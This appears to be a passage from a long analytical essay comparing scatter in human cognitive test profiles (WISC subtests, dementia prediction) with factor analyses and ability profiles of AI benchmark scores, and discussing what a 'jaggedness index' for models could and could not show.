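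A difference between a child's scores is statistically significant if measurement error would rarely produce it when the true scores were equal. Most people's true scores differ, so a significant difference can be common. On the 1974 edition, a difference of 12 points between two scores could be significant even though about 35% of all children would have one at least that large. To call a profile unusual, a psychologist needs a base rate, the share of ordinary people whose profiles are at least as uneven.

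Even a real difference in an index score may not reflect a difference in the ability the index is named after. The fifth edition groups its ten main subtests into five pairs, and each pair gives an index score for a broader ability such as working memory or fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems). De Jong simulated a million children so that he would know both their underlying abilities and their test scores. Of the children whose processing speed index was significantly below their overall score, about 73% were also weak in the underlying ability. For fluid reasoning, the share was only about 40%. Roughly a quarter of all the simulated children were that weak in any given ability, so a low fluid reasoning index is only slight evidence of a weakness in fluid reasoning.

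Fluid reasoning did so badly because the difference between its index and the overall score depended more on skills specific to its two subtests than on the broader ability. Those skills accounted for 49% of the variance in that difference, and the broader ability for only 8.5%. A child may therefore do badly on that kind of puzzle every time and still reason well.

De Jong suggests that psychologists keep reading profiles anyway partly because university courses still teach the practice, and partly because the test's publisher automatically supplies a list of strengths and weaknesses, which tempts people to explain them. An official jaggedness index on every model's data sheet could well create the same temptation.

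### Kaufman's defence

Kaufman meant examiners to check each pattern in a profile against the child's behaviour, history and other test results. He held that a pattern with such support "becomes reliable by virtue of its cross-validation". He also objected that group data cannot settle what a profile means for one child.

The objection about group data is partly valid for the achievement studies. A regression estimates one effect for everybody, so it could miss a rare pattern that matters greatly for a few children. But the objection doesn't apply to the retest study, because Watkins and Canivez compared each child's profile only with the same child's later profile.

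The argument from cross-validation is weaker than it looks. When a teacher says that a child forgets instructions, a matching weakness in memory on the profile adds little evidence of a lasting problem if such weaknesses recur only at chance levels. And since most children have several weaknesses, the examiner will often find one that fits the teacher's report. Watkins and Canivez cite research showing that psychologists are especially prone to error when they informally combine unreliable scores with other information. That research is about clinical judgment in general, so it does not rule out that some examiners can do what Kaufman described. A direct test would give some examiners the profile and others only the IQ and case history, then compare how well they predicted each child's progress.

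### Scatter and dementia

Researchers who study ageing call scatter across tests "dispersion". They usually calculate it like the jaggedness index, but without the clipping. In 2008 Roee Holtzer and colleagues reported that adding dispersion to people's scores on the individual tests slightly improved the prediction of dementia.

In *Intraindividual Variability in Domain-Specific Cognition and Risk of Mild Cognitive Impairment*, Vaughan, Leng and colleagues (2013) followed a larger group of 2,305 American women, with an average age of 74, for an average of 5.3 years. None had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a less severe decline that often precedes it, when they first took seven tests of memory, vocabulary, attention and other abilities. Of the 2,066 women in the analysis, 45 developed probable dementia. Their scatter at the start averaged 0.92, compared with 0.80 for women who stayed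 well.

The published hazard ratios compare the rate of new dementia diagnoses in women whose scatter differs by 1.0. Few women differ by that much, because the standard deviation of scatter in the group was only 0.26. The last column below converts the ratios to a difference of 0.26.

| Adjusted for age, education, hormone treatment and | Hazard ratio for 1.0 more scatter | Hazard ratio for 0.26 more scatter |
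|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.72 | 1.50 |
| Average test score | 4.15 | 1.45 |
| Verbal memory score | 2.19 (not significant) | 1.23 |

Scatter added information beyond the average score, since controlling for the average hardly changed the result. Controlling for verbal memory alone removed about half of the effect on the logarithmic scale that these models use, and the rest could have been chance. With only 45 cases, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Average score was a much stronger predictor than scatter. Women whose average score was one standard deviation lower had nearly four times the rate of dementia, compared with one and a half times for scatter.

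Scatter at the start did not predict mild cognitive impairment. Vaughan and colleagues also measured how differently each woman's seven scores changed over the years. After they controlled for starting scores, average decline and decline in verbal memory, this measure predicted mild cognitive impairment but not dementia. The changes came from tests during the follow-up period, so the result may be closer to detecting a decline in progress than to forecasting one.

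Halliday, Stawski and colleagues (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests*, compared 30 healthy older adults with 23 who had mild cognitive impairment and 7 who had probable Alzheimer's disease. Average scatter was 16.4 points in the Alzheimer's group, 7.4 in the mild impairment group and 7.9 in the healthy group. They tested everyone once, after the impairments had appeared, so the study shows an association rather than a prediction. They also didn't control for people's average scores or for single low scores. An Alzheimer's diagnosis required very low scores in memory and one other area. Although the researchers calculated scatter from different tests, ordinary scores might have separated the groups just as well.

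The largest of the three studies is *Global and domain-specific cognitive intraindividual variability associations with neurodegenerative diagnoses* by Terao, Erani and colleagues (2026). It includes 20,715 people who were cognitively normal at their first visit, 3,077 of whom later developed mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The third of participants with the most scatter developed these conditions at 3.8 times the rate of the third with the least. Up to 1,717 participants had autopsies, on average about eight years after their first tests. Those with more scatter had more severe brain damage on 8 of 17 measures, including the plaques and tangles of Alzheimer's disease. These associations were modest. For example, each additional standard deviation of scatter was associated with about 17% higher odds of a worse overall grade of Alzheimer's damage.

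The autopsies make it hard to dismiss scatter as pure noise. But the index was the coefficient of variation, which divides by the mean, so a low average raises it. Terao and colleagues did not control for the mean separately, so some of the 3.8 may simply reflect lower ability. The index also averaged 0.89, which is puzzling because the paper describes converting the scores to T-scores, which have a population mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A typical participant's scores would need a standard deviation of about 44 points to produce that average. Raw scores, which mix seconds on timed tests with counts of remembered words, could produce such values more easily. If the calculation used raw scores, slow times on one or two tests might account for part of the result.

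The researchers cite their own group's review of 44 articles, which found strong evidence that scatter relates to Alzheimer's outcomes even after adjusting for average performance. They also say it is unclear whether scatter is better than the cut-off scores clinics already use. So in older adults, there is fair evidence that scatter adds predictive information beyond average performance, but not beyond a low score on the right test.

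### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because the school researchers used a stricter test. They entered children's overall score level into their predictions before scatter, or matched children on it. Of the three ageing studies, only Vaughan and colleagues controlled for the average score separately, and the association between scatter and dementia shrank when they controlled for memory.

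The outcomes also differ. Reading and mathematics draw on many abilities, and a child can often make up for a weakness in one with a strength in another, so the average is a good predictor. Dementia damages some abilities before others, so the scatter among the women who later developed it was partly a by-product of the disease. At the start, their verbal memory was already 1.1 standard deviations below the group average, but their finger-tapping speed was only about 0.25 below.

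Scatter of this kind can contain information that the average lacks. A woman who used to score +1 on all seven tests might now score −0.5 on memory. Her average would still be about +0.8, and a memory score of −0.5 is not unusual, but the gap between it and her other scores suggests that something has changed. Scatter could therefore, in principle, predict better than either the average or the low score. Most schoolchildren have had no such decline, and their scores are uneven because of ordinary differences in ability, the quirks of particular subtests and measurement error.

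Scatter also seems less stable in children than in older adults. Large gaps between a child's best and worst subtests recurred at close to chance levels, so they could hardly predict an outcome years later. Terao and colleagues, by contrast, describe scatter in older adults as relatively stable over time.

### Three tests for a scatter index

The record in people suggests three tests for any index of scatter, including one for AI models.

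A result is stable if a second, equally reasonable set of questions gives a similar one. For a model, both the overall index and the strengths and weaknesses behind it should recur, because a hospital choosing a model for staff rotas needs to know whether scheduling really is the weak spot.

A jaggedness index of 1.0 means little without the base rate, which is the share of models of similar ability with an index at least that high. A statistically significant difference between two benchmark scores means even less, because with enough questions almost any difference becomes significant.

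The test of incremental validity should start with the average score, as in the school studies. Because the dementia research shows that the average isn't enough, an evaluator should also include the model's score on the task that matters, or its lowest score, before adding scatter. If a model is bad at reading medical charts, a hospital can learn that from the chart-reading score, and a scatter index that only reflects the same weakness gives the hospital no new information.

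Models differ from people most in stability. A child gets tired, remembers the questions and grows up between sittings. A developer can freeze a model and test it thousands of times, with fresh questions and no memory of earlier ones, until sampling error is negligible. Nobody would have to wonder, as Kaufman and his critics did with children, whether the test was noisy or the test-taker had changed. But a new version can replace the model within months, and the developer would have to measure its profile again.

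Repeating the same test would not solve the problem that de Jong found with fluid reasoning. If a reasoning benchmark mostly measures skill at one style of puzzle, a thousand runs will measure that skill very precisely. Only different kinds of reasoning tests can show whether a low score reflects a broader weakness.

Base rates and incremental validity are harder to establish for models than for people because there are few models. Watkins and Glutting studied 1,656 children. Suppose that average ability explains half of the variation in how often models fail unexpectedly, and that scatter explains another 2%. A study would need about 190 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that 2%. With 30 models, scatter would have to explain about another 11% of the variation, instead of 2%, for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Many models also share training data and methods, or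 are versions of one another, so 30 models provide less evidence than 30 unrelated children would.

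## Factor analyses of benchmark scores

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, with correlations between tests averaging about 0.45 to 0.50. Correlations between AI benchmarks are higher, typically 0.6 to 0.8, and a single statistical dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. If AI skills were as loosely connected as Mitchell suggests, the benchmark correlations would be lower than the human ones. AI capabilities can still be jagged, because correlations only compare models with each other and don't measure how hard a task is for all of them.

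### Components and factors

Principal component analysis and factor analysis both start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Analysts usually convert each column to z-scores, which compare each model with the other models rather than with people. They then look for a few dimensions that reproduce the correlations between the columns.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The next component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. Since K standardised benchmarks have a total variance of K, a component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by K. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the first eigenvalue is

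1 + (K − 1)r

and all the others are 1 − r. With five benchmarks that correlate at 0.8, the first eigenvalue is 4.2, which is 84% of the total, and the other four are 0.2 each.

Factor analysis assumes that unobserved abilities produce the scores. With a single factor, a model's standardised score w on benchmark j is

w = λⱼg + u

where g is the model's general ability, λⱼ is the benchmark's loading and u is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. Two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. In the five-benchmark example, each loading would be about 0.89 and the factor would explain 80% of the variance. The component's 84% is higher because a component also absorbs some of the variance that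 is specific to single benchmarks.

Twelve benchmarks produce twelve components, most of which reflect little but noise. Kaiser's rule keeps those with an eigenvalue above 1, which means they account for more variance than a single benchmark does. Parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding random ones. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), nine models had scores on each of six benchmarks, and the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep that component, but parallel analysis rejects it because the threshold from random tables was 1.92.

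Analysts then usually rotate the factors, redistributing the explained variance among them so that each benchmark loads mainly on one. This makes the factors easier to name, but it also spreads any general ability across all of them. An analysis can therefore produce three rotated factors of similar size even when the benchmarks share one strong general factor.

### Three factors, one factor or eight

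Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published one of the first such studies of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models, many of them versions of GPT-3 or its contemporaries, on 27 tasks. A method that weighs fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. The comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

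The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Putting that average into the eigenvalue formula shows that the first component explains at least about 58% of the variance. The data therefore contained a strong general dimension before the rotation divided it among the three factors.

Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, also showed signs of a trade-off. Models that had it tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Those models may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a developer's choices can change the shape of a profile as well as its level.

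In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. They expected four group factors under a general one, as in theories of human intelligence, but that model did not give an interpretable solution. In their final model, a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. The model also had a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

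The average correlation between the tests was 0.73, higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac attribute some of the difference to the longer tests that models take, because random error weakens correlations less on longer tests. On the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. The full set of tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human battery and included no spatial tasks.

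At the other extreme, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracted eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. The researchers combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance, which keeps adding factors even if they explain no more than chance would. Some of the eight look weak. The highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" was 0.38, so that factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task. But the same eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed 30% of the models at random, so they are probably not just noise. Two models with almost identical ratings from human voters, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different scores on the eight factors.

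These results conflict less than they appear to. The number of factors found depends heavily on the retention rule, the tasks and the models, and none of the three studies rules out a large general dimension with smaller ones beneath it.

### Recent benchmark tables

Newer studies mostly find one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76.

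Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, from a July 2026 snapshot of the same firm's leaderboard. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools, which one might expect to need different abilities from exam questions. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the random threshold of 1.57, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

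Scores on creativity benchmarks show a similar pattern. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance across six creative domains and 83 models. The factor persisted after controlling for fluid reasoning.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or domains | Share of variance in the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
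| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares are only roughly comparable, since some come from components and others from factors.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a smaller first component, which explained about half of the variance. Its benchmarks were more varied, including video and computer use, and many scores were missing. A second component was borderline significant.

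Epoch AI also publishes rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

These correlations are the rationale for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 150, and the index uses each model's best score on a benchmark across all settings.

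The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, partly because each benchmark contributes to the index. It doesn't measure a model's relative strengths across benchmarks. If two models have the same index, the method predicts the same score for both on any given benchmark and treats any difference in their strengths as error.

### Why one factor does not mean an even profile

Suppose three models take three tasks:

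| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 30 |

Each model scores 5 points more than the previous one on every task, so each pair of tasks has a correlation of 1. The first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 3 and the others are 0, so one factor explains all the variance, even though every model scores 60 points lower on task 3 than on task 1.

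Standardising removes that gap because all three models share the weakness on task 3. The averages for the three tasks are 85, 55 and 25, each with a standard deviation of 5. Model A's standardised score is therefore −1 on every task, model B's is 0 and model C's is +1.

We need human scores to tell whether these profiles are uneven in the sense of the jaggedness index. If people average 50 on every task with a standard deviation of 15, model A has z-scores of +2, 0 and −2, and all three models have a jaggedness index of 1.63. If people instead average 80, 50 and 20, because task 3 is harder, the index is 0 for all three models. The correlations between the tasks are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to tell whether a set of models is very jagged or perfectly smooth.

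The general relationship is easy to write down. Let M and S be the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores on a task, and μ and σ those of people. A model's human-referenced z-score is then

z = (M − μ)/σ + (S/σ)w

where w is its score standardised against the other models. The first term is the same for every model. It is the typical AI profile, showing where models in general are strong or weak compared with people. Factor analysis works only with w, so it cannot detect this part of the profile.

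The general factor itself can also produce unevenness. If S/σ is larger for mathematics than for chart reading, an improvement in general ability raises the mathematics z-score by more. A model with a perfectly flat w can therefore become more uneven relative to people as it improves.

The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks by the abilities they demand, argues that it is "inconsistent" to say that language models are jagged and also have only one to three underlying capabilities. The three-model example shows that both can be true if jaggedness means unevenness compared with people. The team would be right if jaggedness meant that models have different strengths from each other, because a single factor that explained all the variation in scores would leave no such differences.

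Their own account of factor analysis explains why the two can coexist. They point out that an ability most models lack produces hardly any variance, so it never appears as a factor. The same is true of an ability that most models have. The number of factors is therefore the number of ways the models in a sample differ, which can be much smaller than the number of things they can or can't do.

Standardising scores can remove large differences in average score between tests. In the study by Ilić and Gignac, models averaged 74% on a sentence-completion test and 18% on school mathematics problems, but the two tests correlated at 0.69. This gap doesn't measure jaggedness, because the study had no human scores and guessing alone would earn 50% on the first test. Haznitrama and colleagues provide a better example. They found one factor in the leaderboard scores, but several prominent models scored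 far below people on simple memory tasks shown as images.

If most unevenness is common to all current models, their jaggedness indices will be similar, and comparing the models is unlikely to show whether unevenness causes harm. The three models in the example have the same index, but a weakness they share could still surprise users of all three.

### Release dates and model size

Newer models are better at almost everything, so benchmark scores correlate even if the underlying abilities are unrelated. In a table that includes both a 2019 model and a 2025 model, the newer one will be far ahead on nearly any pair of tests. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long span of model release dates tend to correlate more highly.

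Researchers can adjust for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing the residuals. In Krakauer's five-benchmark table, the adjustment reduced the first component from 90% to 77% of the variance. In Zhu's three-factor analysis, it reduced the first factor's share of the variance shared across benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for that drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so the drop could be large or zero. In both studies, parallel analysis still supported a single dimension after the adjustment.

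Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size, meaning the number of adjustable values in a model. According to Zhu, Kearns found that adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. But Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of only 0.54 between size and their general factor, so size accounts for about 29% of the variation in it.

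Adjusting for date or size shows that a leaderboard covering several years exaggerates how well one number distinguishes the models a buyer would choose between today. It does not show that general ability is an illusion. Larger and newer models may score higher because they are more capable across the board, and the adjustments remove that improvement too.

### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialise. He grouped models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each: general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

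| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is very weak evidence. With only four models and four benchmarks, unrelated scores would typically give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test.

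The fall from 92% to 80% is harder to dismiss, but it need not mean that models became more specialised. Suppose that general ability has a variance of 9 across a group of models, and that skills specific to each benchmark have a variance of 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and with four benchmarks the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. If general ability in the next group has a variance of only 1, and the specific skills vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5%. That is a larger drop than the one in Krakauer's table, even though individual models are no more uneven than before.

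Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He reads this as a sign that improving one ability comes at the expense of another, but five unrelated skills would have an average correlation of −0.25 after this step. The component has nearly equal weights on the five benchmarks, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average, and any score above that average has to be offset by others below it. The particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, and school mathematics and coding at +0.53, so there may be two smaller groups of abilities beneath the general one.

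### Related models, ceilings and gaps in the data

Factor analysis normally treats each model as a separate case, but many models are near-copies of one another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard on which numerous entries are modified or merged versions of a few original models. Counting these entries separately pulls the factors towards whatever distinguishes the largest model families.

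Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing those with similar scores or names, and got much the same results with less strict filters. *CogBattery* (2026) accounts for related models by resampling whole families (23 families for 54 models) and by testing predictions on a family left out of the analysis. But even unrelated developers train on overlapping internet text, which can give their models common strengths and weaknesses. Standardising the scores would remove these from the profiles.

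When a benchmark is saturated, the best models score close to the maximum and differ only by a few questions and some noise, so the benchmark's correlations with other tests tend to fall. A general factor can then appear to weaken because the tests have become too easy. Tasks that every model fails completely are also uninformative to a factor analysis, even if they matter a great deal to users.

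Missing scores are common, and the gaps are not random. Krakauer's full table has 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the cells contain a score. Early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks, and developers often stop reporting older benchmarks for new models. Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis therefore uses only 19 models.

Zhu kept only the 96 of 421 configurations that had all 12 scores, and left out the one benchmark that uses images because including it would have cut the sample to 66 or fewer. The analysis therefore covers a narrower range of abilities and omits image tasks, a known weak spot for AI models.

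Epoch AI filled in missing benchmark scores in its component analysis with estimates from the five most similar models. This can hide a model's unusual weakness if nobody ran the relevant test. Epoch AI's published correlations don't require such estimates, but some may be based on as few as five models. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.73 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.98. The median correlation across many pairs of benchmarks is more reliable than the correlation for any single pair.

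### Differences in shape between models

Models can have different strengths even when there is a strong general factor. With 12 benchmarks and an average correlation of 0.79, as in Zhu's data, the formula used earlier for human profiles gives a typical scatter of 0.44 for a model compared with other models. People taking 12 tests that correlate at 0.50 would have a typical scatter of 0.68 compared with other people. By this measure models have flatter profiles than people do, although the range from weak to strong models is so wide that differences within a model's profile look small by comparison.

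The leaderboard data from Hardy and colleagues give another estimate. They had over 4,000 models and six benchmarks, and preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also divided the variance in scores among benchmarks, model architectures, contributors (roughly, whoever submitted the model) and types of tuning, with all the combinations of these. Adding up their figures gives four groups:

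| Source of variance in scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Some benchmarks are harder than others | 43% |
| Some kinds of model score higher overall | 27% |
| Some kinds of model do relatively better on particular benchmarks | 15% |
| Residual | 15% |

Differences in relative strengths are therefore about half as large as differences in overall level. This is a rough guide, because many combinations had few models and Hardy and colleagues advise against relying on the individual estimates for those combinations.

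Hardy and colleagues give no single figure for how much of the ranking is noise. Benchmark difficulty can't affect the order when all models take the same tests. The residual is about a quarter of the 57% of variance that remains after excluding difficulty, but it contains real differences between individual models as well as random error. Contributors account for 9% of the total variance. Hardy and colleagues treat this as noise for someone comparing architectures, but as useful information for someone interested in training methods, because contributors use different data and tuning.

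After adjusting for such influences, the ranking of models by general ability had a correlation of 0.86 with the original ranking. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% kept its place in that group. A leaderboard can therefore separate good models from poor ones quite well and still be a bad way to choose among the best.

Instruction tuning also affected the shape of models' capability profiles. Tuned models did better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark. They also tended to do worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about less clear-cut problems, but this effect was much less consistent.

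Epoch AI's second component also points to developers' priorities. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and other work by agents.

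Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both would produce high correlations between benchmarks. In the deep world, a high general score would also predict good performance on tasks that no developer has worked on, whereas in the contingent world it would be of little use for predicting this. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. A benchmark of something unusual and absent from the training data would be a better test, but outsiders rarely know what the training data contain.

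Zhu tested whether the shape of a profile helps predict a benchmark score beyond what the average predicts. School psychologists ran a similar test, of incremental validity, on children's profiles. Zhu left out each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other 11. The average of the other scores explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors, which contain some information about shape, explained 80.8%. The improvement was statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, but with methods based on decision trees the average did better than the factors. The other three work benchmarks stayed among the predictors, which probably made the task easier.

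That gain of about four percentage points is similar to the 5% to 8% that profile shape added to predictions of children's reading and mathematics. Neither gain came from scatter, which the jaggedness index measures. Zhu's outcome was also another benchmark score, not an unexpected failure.

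## Ability profiles built from human norms and task demands

Factor analysis derives its dimensions from the differences between models, so it misses any weakness they all share. Researchers can instead choose the dimensions in advance, from theories of human ability or from what tasks require, and score each model on them. These profiles can reveal shared weaknesses. One method, ADeLe, also predicts which questions a particular model will get wrong, though less accurately on unfamiliar benchmarks.

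### Scorecards based on human abilities

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the dominant account of how human mental abilities are organized. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, acquired knowledge and skill. John Horn added more abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data that arranged mental abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow skills, such as spelling or memory span. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, and the top layer is general ability.

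*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses the theory to define artificial general intelligence as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well on mathematics and on reading and writing, but scored close to zero on storing new long-term memories.

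The percentage is an average of the ten scores, so it doesn't show how uneven they are. Like the jaggedness index, it weights them equally, even though the importance of each ability depends on the task. Poor memory for past conversations might not matter to someone who wants a paragraph translated, but it could make a model useless as a long-term assistant.

In June 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published another set of nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and social interaction. Each scale has five levels, and the OECD placed leading systems at level 2 or 3 on all of them. As the ADeLe Team points out, experts assign these levels instead of calculating them from test results. This lets the OECD cover abilities that are hard to test, such as robotics, but most of the unevenness in a profile disappears when every score is a 2 or a 3.

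### When a test is hard for different reasons

A test designed for people may not measure the same ability in a model. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One tested spatial working memory by having the player look for tokens hidden in boxes while trying not to reopen boxes known to be empty. But the models received a record of all their earlier moves at every turn.

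Eleven people took the same test without a record and scored about 0.96 out of 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one. A record raised their overall average to 0.98. Several models scored near zero on the hard picture version even with the record. In one comparison, adding a text description of what the picture already showed raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. "Working memory" is a misleading label for the models' scores because the models had trouble using information they had already been given, while people mainly had trouble remembering the boxes.

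The second test was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. People average 81% on the picture version, but a small group got only 43% right when letters and symbols replaced the pictures. Models, by contrast, did better with text. The best models matched or beat the human groups on the text versions of all three tests, including one of adapting to unannounced rule changes. A profile's single score for fluid reasoning would therefore depend heavily on whether the tester used pictures.

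Haznitrama and colleagues also compared the shapes of people's and models' profiles, meaning which versions of the tests were harder for each. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro correlated with people about as strongly, at 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below, so they did relatively well where people struggled. Models' profiles may become more human in shape as the models improve, but two models and eleven people are weak evidence for that.

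Some of these differences are also noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs.

### People and models on one scale

A single index of ability can't describe both people and models accurately. On an index like Epoch AI's, the expected score on every benchmark rises with ability, so a person or model that ranks higher should do better on all of them. But most people get nearly everything right on the ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. Ranking people above these models would wrongly imply that people do better on GPQA, and ranking them below would wrongly imply that the models do better on the puzzles.

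A version of the index from September 2026 has four abilities instead of one, and treats groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. Leaving out random guessing, the expected score on a benchmark is

σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − b)

where the θs are the test-taker's abilities, the w's are how much the benchmark draws on each, b is its difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a person has a fluid reasoning ability of 2 and a science ability of −1. With a difficulty of 0, the person would score 88% on a pure reasoning benchmark and 27% on a pure science one. A model with the two abilities reversed would have the opposite scores.

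| Ability | Position of the best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Fluid intelligence | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks with many steps) | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unclear, because nobody had run most of them on recent models |

AI ranks high in science partly because the tests reward broad recall. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 81% and expert chemists averaged 43%, but a chemist can do good research without knowing all of chemistry.

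These positions are less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis found different abilities unless extra assumptions were added. One assumption was that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, which rules out one kind of human unevenness. Even with the assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those four the best models still ranked lower than average adults on fluid intelligence.

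The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, because it adds them together. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires all its abilities at once, but could not get it to converge. The index may therefore overrate uneven models on tasks where lacking one ability is enough to cause failure.

### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, starts from the questions instead of the test-takers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate how much of each of 18 things a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more:

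- Eleven scales are for abilities. They cover attention, understanding language, expression, abstraction, logic, quantities, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds, plus three kinds of metacognition, such as knowing what one doesn't know.
- Five are for knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life.
- Two are for other sources of difficulty. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

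A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing. It is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

In a well-known test of social understanding, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might be rated level 4 on modelling other minds but level 0 on quantities. The ratings separate demands that a benchmark's name groups together. For example, a question with ten easy additions has the same quantitative demand as a question with one, but a higher volume. A model that fails the longer question may struggle with long tasks rather than with arithmetic.

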